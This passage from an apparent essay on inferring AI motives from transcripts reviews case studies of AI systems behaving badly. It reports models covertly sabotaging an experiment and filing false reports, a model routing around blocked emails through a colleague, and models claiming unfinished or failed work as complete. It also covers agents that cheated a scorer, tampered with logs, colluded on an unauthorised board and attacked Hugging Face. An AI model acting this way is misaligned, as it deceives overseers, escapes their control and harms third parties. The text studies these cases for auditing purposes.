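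GPT-5.5 is harder to judge. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models in such cases generally failed to detect the harm, which fits the absence of any mention of the fraud in GPT-5.5's trace. But a trace can omit the factor that decided an answer, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 missed the fraud. The nearby runs show that it could recognise the fraud, but not whether it did in this run. Later in the run, GPT-5.5 refused to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. It may have understood the fraud only at that point, or it may have tolerated it until the request became too blatant.

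An auditor could test this by keeping the documents the same and changing what the founder appears to want. In one version, he would ask for a short, friendly reply to an investor who had questioned the figure, and in the other, for a complete explanation of it. If GPT-5.5 omitted the payment equally often in both, it probably overlooked it. If it mentioned the payment only when he wanted a complete answer, it had presumably noticed the payment and left it out of the friendly reply to please him.

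Even in the Gemini case, the choice may not reflect a learned preference. Gemini read old messages, written for the simulation, in which "it" had objected to the experiment, and it may have been continuing the character in them. The fictional team had earlier used the same procedure to remove a model's representations of violence and deception. Giving Gemini that experiment, with a similar record of objections, would help show whether it protects consent in particular or just acts on any objection in its history.

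In a third case, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a published safety result was misleading. Management told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave a hesitant colleague files and reasons to act, told her she didn't have to be a whistleblower, and drafted the message she eventually posted. Lynch and colleagues found moral conflict rather than calculated manipulation in its hidden reasoning. They had no reliable automated way to count such cases, because no single act is decisive and each step looks reasonable by itself.

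### What a case can establish without a control

A case report can show that a behaviour is possible, and a detailed one can rule out particular innocent explanations, as Gemini's plan and false report rule out an accident. But a case report can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against some of the models. Twenty runs also give imprecise estimates. Gemini intervened covertly in 11, which gives a 95% interval of 34% to 74%, and a model that never did so in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

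A case also can't show whether a feature of the transcript contributed to the behaviour unless the reader knows how often that feature appears when the behaviour doesn't. Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test in 7 of its 11 covert runs (64%) and in 5 of the other 9 (56%). With so few runs, that difference is very little evidence that Gemini sabotaged the experiment because it thought nothing was real.

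If a trace mentions a model's objection before the model sabotages an experiment, the auditor also needs to know how often traces mention that objection before the model complies, to judge whether it was the motive. Most published cases leave out the uneventful runs, so readers can't make this comparison. Lynch and colleagues published all their runs for the scenarios they counted, but a GPT-5.5 judge sorted them, including GPT-5.5's own runs, and the published intervals don't account for the judge's errors.

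Models may also recognise a test without writing that they do, and behave differently as a result. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. A model that behaves well in simulations may therefore do so partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

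### Models that oversell their work

Reports from everyday use avoid the artificial setting but give the auditor even less control. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's own experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large tasks that are hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without making this clear.

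In one example, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors and failed, but the model reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked about the problem later, the model correctly answered that the script had failed. In another example, he asked for a thorough rewrite of some code, but the model added new functions and left the program using the old ones. It described this as an "additive approach". It said that it had not done the rewrite only after he asked directly.

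Greenblatt thinks the models seek to appear successful. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete, leaving the models with a mixture of drives and rules of thumb rather than one coherent goal. Motivated reasoning and confabulation (making up a plausible reason without knowing the real one) then help produce excuses, such as the models' claims to be short of time when they had no deadline. He doesn't think they were deliberately sabotaging his work.

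He admits that this account involves "psychologizing", and says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects what a model is trying to do or what it is able to do. When he challenged one model about its excuses, it agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop. He gives its answer little weight because the model probably has too little insight into itself to add much to what another model could infer from the transcript. He also uses models for unusually long and difficult tasks, where such problems are likely to be worse.

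The models' quick admissions under questioning are Greenblatt's most interesting evidence, but they don't show that the models knew the truth when they wrote their reports, because a direct question may make a model check something it hadn't considered. The direction of the errors is more suggestive, since a merely careless model should sometimes report a failure that didn't happen or undersell good work. Greenblatt almost never saw a model say it was unsure whether it had done a good job. Even this could come from imitating the confident style of most project reports.

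An identity swap could help separate these explanations. Two copies of a model would summarise the same unfinished project, one believing that it had done the work and the other that a stranger had. If both left out the same problems, a confident style or poor checking would be enough to explain the omissions. If the copy that believed it had done the work left out more, it would be biased towards its own work. Greenblatt found that separate reviewer models gave a more accurate picture, although the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded them too. But reviewers usually get different instructions and start fresh, so this comparison changes several things at once.

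The comments under the post mostly extend his argument. One reader described similar behaviour in a public experiment called AI Village, where agents marked hacking exercises as complete without doing them and used a chess program in a tournament meant for the agents themselves. Another expected a lot of cheating in automated safety research, but also real progress.

The main evidence on the other side comes from developers. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, Anthropic calls it its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin. Greenblatt expected only a modest improvement on his kind of task. He cites the card's finding that the model cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

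An impossible task is a good test of cheating because a model can't pass it honestly or by an innocent mistake. It doesn't test whether a model grades its own work too kindly, since a model that admits cheating could have the same cheating rate as one that hides it. OpenAI's tests come a little closer to measuring this, because GPT-6 Astra tended to present a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation. Neither approach compares how a model grades its own work with how it grades identical work by someone else.

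Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. He expects it to last longer on work that experts find hard to judge. If he is right, most of the remaining errors will be in work where an auditor has no correct answer to compare them with.

### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators then had a much larger collection of transcripts to examine. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

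The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, in separate environments. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

The order of events supports this. In his summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents whose only goal was to answer the tasks would have had less reason to continue. The message board also provided evidence that a single agent's trace can't, because the agents wrote the messages to coordinate, and misdescribing their aim would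 often have hindered their work.

Individual records were less dependable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning they gave a false picture of what had happened. In a post reprinted by The Code, one investigator said the team had got a fairly good overall understanding of some topics, including whether the agents knew their actions were unwanted. With so many agents, a few false records don't necessarily change the overall picture, unless they are the ones that matter most.

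A reader who commented on an investigator's post for Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation. The agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped. This is compatible with the investigators' conclusion, because an agent might want to understand the scorer only in order to pass. The two explanations differ about what the agents would do if they could pass honestly, or if nobody scored the test. The July records can't show this, because every agent took a scored test.

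Some agents behaved differently in similar circumstances. A reader of the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out one that judged another agent's uploads malicious and decided not to take part. This shows that at least one agent could recognise the attack, so it is less likely that the agents generally misunderstood what was happening. But the agents saw different messages at different times, so comparing those that joined with those that refused is not a controlled test of why they did so.

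OpenAI also drew criticism in the comments there for setting very restrictive terms for access while taking credit for an independent investigation. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed no additional information that was important to the conclusions. That statement addresses what the investigators saw, but not whether six days were enough to look for evidence against their explanation.

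According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to go further and determine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Much of the work would require experiments as well as records. Investigators could, for example, run copies of the agents in a sealed environment, tell some of them exactly how the scorer works, and tell others that nobody will record their score. Explaining the scorer should largely stop the attack if curiosity about it was the motive, whereas telling agents that their score won't be recorded should have the greater effect if they wanted to pass.
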